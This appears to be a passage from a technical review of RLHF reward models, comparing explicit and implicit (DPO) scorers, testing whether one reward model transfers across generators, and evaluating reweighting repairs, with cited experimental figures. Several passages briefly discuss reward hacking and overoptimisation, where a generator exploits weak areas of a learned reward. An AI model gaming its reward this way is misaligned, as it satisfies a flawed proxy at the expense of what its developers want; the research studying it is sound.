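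Swamy and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because reward models make better use of varied data than generators do. The human comparisons included summaries from many systems, so they built a narrower dataset in which the supervised model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. If variety explained the gap, the gap should be smaller on this dataset. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, online DPO from the supervised model 58.8%, and offline followed by online DPO 65.2%. Swamy and colleagues emphasise the last figure, an improvement of 8.4 points over offline DPO, close to the 9.6 points in the original experiment.

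When both procedures started from the supervised model, the advantage of the separate reward model fell from 6.4 points to 2.0, which is within sampling error. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since online DPO here amounts to relabelling the same model's summaries with a learned imitation of GPT-4o. But the gap would also be expected to shrink if much of the original 6.4 points came from offline DPO's use of other systems' summaries. The 8.4-point improvement doesn't show which explanation is right, because it compares two rounds of training with one. The main experiment included a second pass of offline DPO for comparison, but the narrow-data results have no such control.

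### Do separate reward models generalise better?

Swamy and colleagues tested a fifth explanation, that reward models generalise better than generators, by comparing three scorers. These were an ordinary explicit reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and a generator's log probability without a reference model, which they call a local reward model. All three started from the same checkpoint and used the same comparisons.

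On unseen human comparisons, the explicit model reached a validation likelihood of 0.593 at 1.4 billion parameters, against 0.567 for the local model and 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. At 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 0.610, 0.598 and 0.545. When the scorers picked the best of up to 25 summaries, the win rates eventually followed the same order. This is a cleaner test of separation than the main experiment, because all the scorers judged the same summaries from the same generator.

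The likelihood figures exaggerate how differently the scorers rank answers, since likelihood also depends on how far apart the scores are. A scorer that orders every pair correctly but always with a gap of 0.1 has a likelihood of only σ(0.1), about 0.525. This dependence on scale could reconcile these results with those of Lin and colleagues, who found equal accuracy on familiar data. The explicit models also trained with ten times the learning rate of the other scorers and half the batch size, so they took twice as many steps. Differences in scale can't explain the best-of-N results, which depend only on ranking, but differences in training might.

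Swamy and colleagues do not reject this explanation, but they do not regard it as complete. It remains unclear why one scorer should generalise better if both start from the same checkpoint and see the same data.

### A simple scorer and a narrower search

Their preferred explanation is the generation-verification gap. On this explanation, training a reward model finds a fairly simple scorer, which narrows the later search to generators that are optimal for a simple reward.

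DPO also fits a reward, but the generator has to express it one step at a time. With an entropy bonus of weight one, the value of choosing a particular next token (a word or word fragment) is

Q(answer so far, next token) = ln Σ exp(r(complete answer)),

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the answer after that token. Suppose answers have two words. After one possible first word the two available endings are worth 2 and 0, and after the other they are both worth 1. The sums are e² + 1, or about 8.4, and 2e, or about 5.4, so the ideal generator starts with the first of these words 61% of the time, although the average ending is worth the same after either. A reward model has to learn only what makes a finished answer good. A generator has to learn the consequences at every step, and in a summary of up to 53 tokens each sum has an astronomical number of terms.

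To support the claim that judging summaries is simpler than writing them, Swamy and colleagues varied the sizes of the reward model and the generator separately. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter generator nearly as well as a reward model as large as the generator. Larger reward models didn't help a small generator either, but larger generators wrote better summaries. These results also suggest that a separate reward model can be much smaller than the generator, at least for summarization.

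Inferring simplicity from size is less secure. Stiennon and colleagues found that larger reward models were steadily more accurate on the same kind of data. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps a generator's output close to its most likely wording, so the 25 summaries of a post may have been too alike for more accurate scoring to make much difference.

### Two predictions of no improvement

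If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of online DPO should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks.

In one experiment, they shortened the summaries to two words. With so few steps, there is little planning to do, and with a single step, one can derive the best generator directly from the rewards. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the pairs of summaries and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Offline DPO raised the win rate of the 1.4-billion-parameter generator from 6.3% to 21.9%. A further round of online DPO raised it by 1.3 points to 23.2%, compared with a gain of 9.6 points for full-length summaries.

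In the other experiment, they kept summaries at their normal length but made them harder to judge by replacing the human labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary matches the words of a reference summary in order. Neither the reward model nor the generator saw the reference. A perfect judge would need the reference for every post, and a model with access to the references could write them out as its summaries. Offline DPO reached a ROUGE-L score of 0.354, and another round of online DPO gave 0.352. There was still room to improve, since a second pass of offline DPO gave 0.358.

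Both results match the hypothesis's predictions, which supports it, since none of the other five hypotheses obviously implies them. But an experiment can fail to show an improvement for many reasons. Twenty-five two-word summaries sampled at a temperature of 0.1 probably include many duplicates, in which case the best and worst differ little and online DPO has little to learn from. The ROUGE-L reward model may have been inaccurate, because it had to predict scores without access to the reference summaries. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 summaries from the supervised model, so offline DPO started with the kind of data that only online DPO had in the main comparison.

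The hypothesis also implies that the gap should close with enough comparisons, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues suggest that summarisation needs far more comparisons than the dataset contains, and that reward models may become more complex as data is added while remaining simpler than the generators. Both explanations are possible, but they leave this prediction untested.

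### Verifying without generating

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (July 2025), Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. If an implicit reward model did worse because it had to learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them, it should be unable to recognise answers that it can't generate. The researchers tested this prediction with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that no efficient general method exists for finding one.

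Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B on pairs of answers to prompts that each described a network. Both answers listed all the network's points, but only the preferred order formed a Hamiltonian cycle. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds. On new networks, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit ones 98.0%. When used to generate answers, however, the implicit models produced no correct cycles, even for networks they had been trained on.

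This is possible because an implicit reward measures a change in probability. A good answer scores well if the generator is more likely to write it than the reference model was, even if the probability is still tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of a correct answer rises by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct cycle once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still need about 45 million attempts, even though it ranks every pair correctly.

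However, the task may suit implicit reward models unusually well. Since every answer lists each point exactly once, an answer is correct if each point connects to the next and the last connects to the first. A generator can encode most of this check by giving a low probability to any next point that isn't connected to the current one. It doesn't need to predict which connected point will eventually complete a cycle, which is the hard part of finding one. The quality of a summary may not break down into such local checks. The experiment therefore disproves the general claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate to be able to verify, but it doesn't establish how much harder implicit scoring is for summaries.

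### Scores that depend on particular tokens

Razin and colleagues propose a different cause: implicit reward models rely on the particular tokens in an answer, while explicit ones rely on the language model's hidden representation of it. They derive this by analyzing how a training step on one comparison changes the score of another answer. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the final layer learns.

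An explicit reward model multiplies the representation h of a prompt and answer by a list of weights. A step on one comparison changes the score of any other answer y by

η · g · h(y) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where η is the learning rate, g is the probability the model had given to the wrong outcome, and the dot between the representations is an inner product, which measures how well they line up. The score of y rises if its representation resembles that of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one. Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No". If the language model represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", and "Never" much as it represents "No", then "Sure" gains on "Never" even though neither word appears in the comparison.

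Suppose an implicit reward model initially gives the four words probabilities of 40% for "Yes", 30% for "No", 20% for "Sure" and 10% for "Never". The training step raises the raw score, or logit, of "Yes" by a small amount c, lowers that of "No" by c, and leaves the other two logits unchanged. The log probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" both fall by about 0.1c, because all the probabilities must still add up to one. Their implicit rewards were equal before training, since the generator was identical to its reference model, and they remain equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting an implicit reward model has exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen words. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are suitable.

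With longer answers, training on a preferred answer can even lower the implicit reward of another answer that means the same thing. The change in an implicit reward is the sum of contributions from every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training answers. When the two tokens are the same and their contexts are similar, the contribution has the expected sign. When the tokens differ but each would be likely in the other's place, the sign can flip, because some of the probability the generator adds to one token is taken from the other. Paraphrases contain such interchangeable tokens.

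Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100% while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, averaged over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Random guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to systematically reverse the preference on paraphrases.

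The training data contain only eight different answers, so a rule about tokens fits them as well as a rule about meaning, and the experiment shows which rule each type of scorer tends to learn. The implicit model could express the right preference, because a generator can assign "Sure" a higher probability than "Never". For one-word answers, training on comparisons that include those words would correct the model. The limit comes from the data, but more comparisons in the same few phrasings wouldn't remove it.

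### Paraphrase, translation and change of subject

In more realistic experiments, Razin and colleagues trained both types from six chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this time updating the hidden representations too. They trained some models on UltraFeedback's general chat comparisons and others on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, they tested changes of wording by having GPT-4.1 reword the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish, and changes of subject by using mathematics and code. For the models trained on RewardMATH, they counted other mathematics problems from RewardBench as a change of wording, and chat and code as a change of subject.

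| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better whenever the wording changed but the subject didn't. The clearest case is RewardMATH, where the implicit models were almost perfect on familiar problems and barely above chance on other mathematics problems. Razin and colleagues also attribute the implicit models' worse results on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs to the change in wording, since new answers there resemble the training answers in meaning but use different words. Rewording and translation still lowered the explicit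 models' scores by nearly nine points, and they had no advantage when the subject changed.

The explicit models also produced wider gaps between two answers' scores in every test, which generally helps reinforcement learning. On ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, the gap averaged 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. On other mathematics problems, it averaged 1.67 for explicit models and 1.04 for implicit ones.

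Razin and colleagues ruled out two simpler causes. The difference remained when they trained explicit models on the representations of all the intermediate tokens, and also when they dropped the reference model from the implicit ones.

Their results only partly agree with those of Lin and colleagues, whose explicit models led by at most 2.7 points on familiar UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 10.6 here. Lin and colleagues used different language models and tuned each type separately, so the size of the lead probably depends on training choices. The two papers also disagree about which type does better on new subjects. Lin and colleagues' explicit model, trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and their implicit model scored 72%, the reverse of the order in the table. It is still unclear whether implicit reward models have any dependable advantage on new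 subjects.

### Where the two accounts conflict

The two accounts mostly answer different questions. Swamy and colleagues ask why RLHF produces better generators than DPO, while Razin and colleagues ask why explicit reward models rank answers more accurately than implicit ones. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may explain the first difference but deny that it explains the second.

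The conflict arises because Swamy and colleagues use their hypothesis to explain both. They argue that implicit scorers fit unseen comparisons less well because they must learn something as complex as a generator, but the Hamiltonian cycles are a counterexample. The revised version of their paper, submitted to ICLR 2026, doesn't discuss this counterexample. Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on tokens may also make DPO's generators worse, which would be a rival explanation of the summarisation results.

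The existing experiments only partly distinguish these explanations. ROUGE-L rewards matching words, so a scorer that relies on particular tokens is at no disadvantage with that metric, and both accounts predict that a separate reward model won't help. On two-word summaries, the separate reward model added almost nothing, which favours the search account. Reliance on tokens should matter at least as much in short answers, since Razin and colleagues' strongest theorem is about single-token answers.

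A better test would use two tasks. The first would have a large generation-verification gap, and both scorers would generalise well on it. The second would have no such gap, and the wording would vary.

| Task | If the narrower search matters | If reliance on tokens matters |
|---|---|---|
| Finding Hamiltonian cycles | Separate reward model helps | Little difference |
| One-word answers with many synonyms, some absent from the comparisons | Little difference | Separate reward model helps |

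On each task, one would train a generator once with offline DPO and once with online DPO, using an explicit reward model to rank its answers. A third run, with an implicit reward model ranking the same answers, would show how much of any improvement comes from fresh answers alone. The networks would have to be small enough for the starting generator to find a cycle occasionally. Razin and colleagues' models never found one, and a reward model's rankings can't train a generator to prefer correct answers if none of the ranked answers are correct.

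## Transfer studies: whether one reward model serves different generators

In the matched comparisons, each reward model usually started from the same language model as the generator it was compared with. But developers often download a reward model that another group trained, or keep an old one when they move to a new generator. If a reward model has captured what people prefer, it should still be useful in these cases, because the quality of an answer doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Transfer studies test this by training a new generator with an old reward model, or by training one generator with reward models of different origins.

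### Fresh agents trained on old rewards

The early evidence comes from simulated robots and grid mazes. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used the original form of RLHF, in which an agent and its reward model learn together. The agent acts, a labeller compares clips of its behaviour, the reward model trains on the comparisons, and the agent trains on the new scores. McKinney and colleagues then froze the finished reward model and used it to train a second agent from random weights. This is about the smallest possible change of generator, since both agents had the same design and learned the same task. A program produced the labels from a known true reward using the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward model's assumptions about the labeller were correct.

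One task was HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward. McKinney and colleagues trained every reward model on 2,000 comparisons but varied the first agent's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps. At each setting, they trained ten reward models and five fresh agents per reward model, for 50 retraining runs. The first agents performed better when they practiced longer, but the fresh agents performed worse. The researchers report that fresh agents frequently did badly on the true reward, though they plot average returns and give no overall failure rate.

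They suspect that the comparisons covered the wrong behaviour. When the first agent practised for 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running, so the reward model was trained on few examples of the clumsy movement that a beginner has to improve on. A fresh agent needed guidance at that stage, which the first agent had already passed.

The second task was a grid with an inner and an outer room, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. Over 20 runs, some fresh agents did much better than the originals, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The original agents had rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons barely constrained the scores there, and the reward models gave some of its cells high scores by accident. When the researchers averaged the scores of five reward networks, these accidental high scores shrank and every fresh agent did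 at least as well as its original. The averaging hardly changed the original agents' performance, so testing only those agents, as is usual, would not have revealed the difference. In a third, simpler grid, fresh agents did slightly better than the originals even without averaging.

McKinney and colleagues conclude that a reward that works only for the agent it was trained alongside is better described as a training aid than as a learned reward. The failures they found mostly look like engineering limits, because less training or averaging five networks reduced them without extra comparisons.

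Later results were more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrected existing proxy rewards with preference feedback and trained new agents on the corrected rewards. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy, the new agents came close to the best possible performance. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agent used during the repair.

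Unlike these agents, a new language model generator is already competent when preference training begins. But it can still give kinds of answers that were rare in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Seventeen reward models and one generator

In the most informative test on language models, Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 predicts how useful a reward model will be. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

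Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT as their generator. It is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with supervised training but no preference training. The 0.87 correlation reported in the first section, between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, comes from this generator's answers to questions from seven test sets. The researchers chose a fairly weak generator on purpose, because stronger ones got most of their 16 answers right, leaving few wrong answers for the reward models to filter out. The correlation may therefore be lower for stronger generators.

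They then trained the same generator by PPO with each of 17 of their own reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. The generator scored 54.1 before training, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Nine of the reward models were well matched to the generator, meaning they started from a Tulu model and their training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. The generators trained with these nine scored between 59.5 and 60.7, although the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. Among the nine, benchmark score had a correlation of 0.72 with best-of-16 results. Its correlation with PPO results was −0.26, which is too weak to show a clear relationship among so few models.

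PPO with a good matched reward model therefore did about as well as DPO, without the six-point advantage that Swamy and colleagues found on summaries. Something other than the reward model's accuracy seems to have limited performance, perhaps the generator's own ability. Malik and colleagues got clearly worse results within the Tulu lineage and prompts only when they trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels. Three such models gave PPO scores of 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

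The remaining five reward models were mismatched. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, and two started from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork, a collection of 80,000 comparisons from existing datasets. The Tulu collection has 270,000 comparisons, labelled by GPT-4o. The table shows only reward models trained at the same learning rate for one pass over their data. Where a cell has two figures, the researchers trained two such models.

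| Starting model | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The first two rows differ only in the starting model. Llama Instruct improved the benchmark score and best-of-16 results but lowered the PPO score by about five points. The same happened with the Tulu comparisons alone, where the PPO score fell by three or four points. These differences are probably not noise, since they are larger than the gaps of 0.8 and 1.3 points between repeated models. The generator scored 54.5 with the reward model that had the highest benchmark score of all 17, only slightly higher than the 54.2 it scored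 with a reward model that performed below chance on the benchmark.

Choosing reward models by their scores on the original RewardBench instead would not have avoided the problem, because all five mismatched models scored higher on it than all nine matched ones.

The two models trained only on Skywork led to low PPO scores of 58.5 and, after a second pass over the data, 57.0. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since PPO used Tulu prompts. But the Tulu collection also has more than three times as many comparisons and includes answers written by Tulu SFT itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. The Skywork-only models also did worse in best-of-16 than eight of the nine matched models, so they may simply have been worse at ranking this generator's answers. The Llama-based models, in contrast, ranked those answers better than any other models in the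 experiment and still failed under PPO. Poor ranking is an incomplete explanation for the Skywork-only models, though, because the ninth matched model did even worse in best-of-16 (48.0) but led to a PPO score of 60.2.

### How close the match has to be

Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and have the same size, architecture and tokenization, so belonging to the same model family was not enough for a reward model to work well with a generator. But the reward model and generator didn't need to start from the same checkpoint. Two of the matched reward models started from a later Tulu model that had already been through DPO and reinforcement learning, and PPO with them scored 59.8 and 59.9. The successful reward models had Tulu's supervised training in common.

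A common lineage can't be a general requirement. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter generator, and developers pretrain models of such different sizes separately, so the two share no checkpoint. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, a reward model built on Llama was the best of four for a Pythia generator. A common lineage may matter because of something that usually accompanies it, such as familiarity with the generator's writing style.

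Malik and colleagues found some evidence of such familiarity. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. The reward models built on each family ranked that family's answers slightly higher than the other reward models did, even when they were trained on the same comparisons.

A preference like this could harm PPO when the reward model and the generator are built from different models, but not when they share one. A Tulu-based reward model would give a similar bonus to nearly everything a Tulu generator normally writes and no bonus when the writing became strange, much like a KL penalty. A Llama-based reward model would favour Tulu answers that sounded like Llama, so PPO could raise the score by imitating that style without improving the answers. This is only a conjecture, since the measured bias was small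 and no experiment has linked it to the PPO results.

Whatever the mechanism, the first two rows of the table fit the definition of an engineering limit. Changing the starting model recovered about five points, with the same comparisons, loss and type of reward model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from their own generator's lineage, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

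The evidence for this advice comes from only one 8-billion-parameter generator and three reward models with a different starting point, all built on Llama Instruct. Malik and colleagues left out reward models with a different tokenizer because combining them with the generator is complicated, so they couldn't test whether a Qwen-based model would do even worse. They scored the tuned generators on benchmark tasks and didn't have people compare the answers.

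### Good at selecting, bad at teaching

The Llama-based reward models were very good at picking out the Tulu generator's better answers, but the generator learned little from them. The reward models may therefore capture the right preference in a form the generator can't use. Razin and colleagues' theorem that different generators can need different reward models allows for this, since the Llama-based models might score the Tulu generator's answers too close together for PPO to improve the generator much.

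Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with the KL penalty reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. The reduction gives the reward about one and a half times as much weight relative to the penalty. That should have improved the result if the penalty had been only slightly too strong, but it is far too little to make up for scores that are, say, ten times too close together. Measuring the variance of each reward model's scores on the generator's answers would directly test whether closely spaced scores explain the gap.

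But good best-of-16 results don't establish that a reward model has captured the preference everywhere PPO might go. Best-of-16 can shift the generator's output by a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, so the test covers only answers that the starting generator is fairly likely to write. PPO can go much further. A generator that does better than the starting one on the PPO objective must have gained more in reward than it pays in penalty, which means

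KL ≤ (gain in average reward) / β.

With β at 0.05, a reward gain of one point allows a divergence of up to 20, and a gain of only 0.09 allows 1.8, the divergence of best-of-16. The Llama-based reward models might score ordinary Tulu answers accurately but misjudge the unusual ones that PPO reaches later, in which case the problem would be overoptimisation.

Malik and colleagues don't report how far PPO moved their generators, and they report only each generator's best checkpoint, so the scores don't show whether training was slow throughout or went well at first and then got worse. Their run with a smaller penalty doesn't help distinguish these cases, because a smaller penalty lets the generator move further and would make overoptimisation worse. A run with a larger penalty would be more informative.

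Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that picking the best of 32 answers shifts a generator about as much as PPO does. By the best-of-N formula, that would put PPO's divergence from the original generator at around 2.5. This may hold for short or heavily penalised runs, but Gao and colleagues found that PPO diverged far more than best-of-N for the same improvement. Selecting from 32 or fewer answers can also be enough to expose a bad reward model. On a set of programming problems, many of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested picked worse answers as the number of samples rose towards 32.

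Best-of-16 also has an advantage unrelated to distance, because the reward model is used during the test. It scores 16 answers to the actual test question and can draw on any facts it learned in its own pretraining. After PPO, the generator answers without the reward model, having been trained on other prompts. If a reward model has learned who wrote an obscure novel, it can pick the one answer that names her, but training on unrelated questions won't teach the generator her name. This could explain why the Llama-based reward models' lead in best-of-16 disappeared under PPO. It doesn't explain why they did worse than the Tulu-based ones, which were used for PPO under the same conditions.

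A larger best-of-N experiment could separate slow learning from overoptimisation. With 1,000 samples, the divergence can reach 5.9. If the Llama-based models fell behind the Tulu-based ones as N grew, they would be misjudging unusual answers. If they kept their lead, their rankings would be sound well beyond the range of best-of-16, and the cause would more likely be the spacing of their scores or PPO itself. Another experiment could have each reward model pick the best of 16 answers and then train the generator on those picks, which would make the spacing irrelevant.

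### What people thought of the tuned generators

Frick and colleagues ran an experiment of this second kind with nine public reward models. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the same answers, and the researchers paired its highest-scoring answer with one chosen at random from its ranking. They trained nine copies of the generator by DPO, one on each reward model's pairs, and entered them in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. They collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The original generator scored 1178, and the table shows how far above or below that each tuned copy scored. Each Arena score has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points.

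| Reward model that ranked the answers | Parameters | Change in Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene, larger version | 70 billion | +38 |
| Athene, smaller version | 8 billion | +31 |
| InternLM2, smaller version | 7 billion | +26 |
| OffsetBias, built on Llama 3 | 8 billion | +22 |
| ArmoRM, built on Llama 3 | 8 billion | +11 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | −2 |
| Skywork, built on Gemma 2 | 27 billion | −5 |
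| InternLM2, larger version | 20 billion | −5 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | −6 |

The largest improvement, 38 points, means people would choose the tuned generator over the original about 55% of the time. Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, but four of the nine, including the largest model, produced no improvement.

Model family doesn't explain these results. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model comes from a different family and developer than the generator, yet it raised the generator's score by 26 points. The Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 belongs to the generator's family and didn't raise the score. The comparison isn't controlled, because the nine reward models also differ in their training data and methods, but it shows that a generator can learn from a reward model from another family when that model only ranks the generator's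 own answers. The Llama-based models in Malik and colleagues' study might therefore also have worked well if used this way.

Frick and colleagues also looked for measurements that predict the Arena scores. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. The best predictor was a reward model's accuracy in predicting human votes between other models' answers. They report an overall correlation of 0.77 for their own benchmark, but with nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They had also compared many combinations of metrics and topics to find those that predicted well.

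Prediction improved slightly, to 0.80, when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model mainly by its weakest category of prompts. They suggest that a generator can exploit any weak area during training. That explanation fits PPO better than their own experiment, in which the generator trained on a fixed set of answers and so could not search for weaknesses. They acknowledge that DPO may need different qualities in a reward model than PPO does, and that their results hold for one generator.

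### Reinforcement learning across model families

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, paired a generator with reward models from other model families, using each reward model both for best-of-16 and for PPO without a KL penalty. The generator was the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and the six reward models came from the InternLM2 family and from Skywork's second series, which builds on Llama. The prompts were real users' questions, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. A larger Qwen model judged how well each answer covered them. The table gives scores averaged over three subject areas.

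| Reward model | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| Skywork, 1B | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3B | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork, 8B | 0.187 | 0.142 |

Two of the reward models more than doubled the generator's score under PPO, so a generator can sometimes learn from a reward model from a different model family. Without a Qwen-based reward model for comparison, the study can't measure how much the mismatch reduced the improvement.

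Ma and colleagues' six reward models ranked in almost the same order under best-of-16 and PPO, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By contrast, among the 14 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on normal labels, the two sets of results had a correlation of −0.54, largely because of the three Llama-based models. One possible reason for the difference is that all six of Ma and colleagues' models were equally unrelated to the generator, so lineage couldn't affect their order.

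Reward models that look similar under light selection can apparently lead to very different generators under heavy optimisation. All six reward models improved the generator when they were only used to choose among 16 answers, and their scores were within 0.05 of one another. Under PPO with no penalty, the scores ranged from 0.077 to 0.333, and two of the generators ended up worse than they began.

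However, the individual PPO scores are unstable. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the generator scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions and 0.022 on society and culture. With the largest InternLM2 model, it scored 0.214 and 0.009. These swings suggest that some training runs collapsed, and repeating them might change the order. The automatic judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's answer pairs, but Gemini wrote those pairs to differ sharply on the points each user cared about. The judge may be less reliable on the output of a small generator after unrestrained PPO.

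The gains also provide little evidence on whether reward models can transmit an individual's preferences. The reward models were given neither the user's history nor the list of points, so they could only reward qualities that satisfy many users, such as clear structure and practical advice.

Ma and colleagues claim that their benchmark predicts these results much better than earlier personalised benchmarks. Its rank correlation was 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. With six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so neither figure is good evidence of a relationship. The smallest InternLM2 model had the lowest accuracy of the six, between 49% and 59% depending on the subject, but came second under both methods. The benchmark's answers come from Gemini, a far more capable model than the generator, so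 accuracy on them may be a poor guide to how a reward model ranks the generator's answers.

InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model did much better than the 20-billion-parameter version in both the Arena experiment, which used a Llama generator, DPO and human voters, and this study, which used a Qwen generator, PPO and an automatic judge. Frick and colleagues had found the larger model slightly more accurate at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, at 63% against 60%. One pair of reward models is limited evidence, but the result held across different generators, training methods and judges, so at least part of the difference in usefulness probably comes from the reward models themselves rather than from how well each one fits a particular generator.

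## Repair experiments: which failures disappear when training changes

If some reward models train generators better than others, changing how a reward model is trained may show why. A repair points to a cause only if it changes one thing at a time. Several published repairs changed two or three things at once, and in at least one of them, most of the improvement seems to have come from a secondary change.

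### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues propose a remedy for distribution shift that needs no new labels. Because the best-fitting reward model can depend on which answers people compared, their five-step procedure refits the model as if the current generator had produced the answers in the old comparisons.

1. Train a reward model in the usual way on comparisons of the starting generator's answers, then tune the generator against it for 100,000 samples.
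2. Give each old pair of answers, A and B, the weight w = [π(A|x) / π₁(A|x)] · [π(B|x) / π₁(B|x)], where π is the current generator and π₁ the starting one.
3. Train the reward model again on the same pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
4. Continue tuning the generator against the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from the current generator instead of the starting one.
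5. Repeat from step 2.

If the current generator writes answer A three times as often as the starting one did, and answer B half as often, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If one answer has become 10 times rarer and the other 20 times rarer, the weight is 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.005. With unlimited comparisons, the refitted reward model is the best available for the current generator's answers.

When comparisons are limited, a few pairs can outweigh the rest. Suppose the current generator gives each token in two 50-token answers 1.2 times its old probability. The pair's weight is then 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million. The paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight but shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a weight ten times larger takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

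Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights in their language model experiments. They first capped each weight at 10 by mixing the two generators' probabilities in the denominator, then raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then 1.0023, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986.

The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label about 278,000 pairs and to judge the tuned generators' answers against reference answers. The table gives win rates after three rounds. The first row averages three runs, and each of the other rows reports a single run.

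| Generator and task | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Refitted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

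The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every comparison, though by only about three points on chat. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably due in part to a bad baseline run, since the same baseline procedure gave the smaller Pythia 62.9%. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Refitting added only about a fifth to the total training time.

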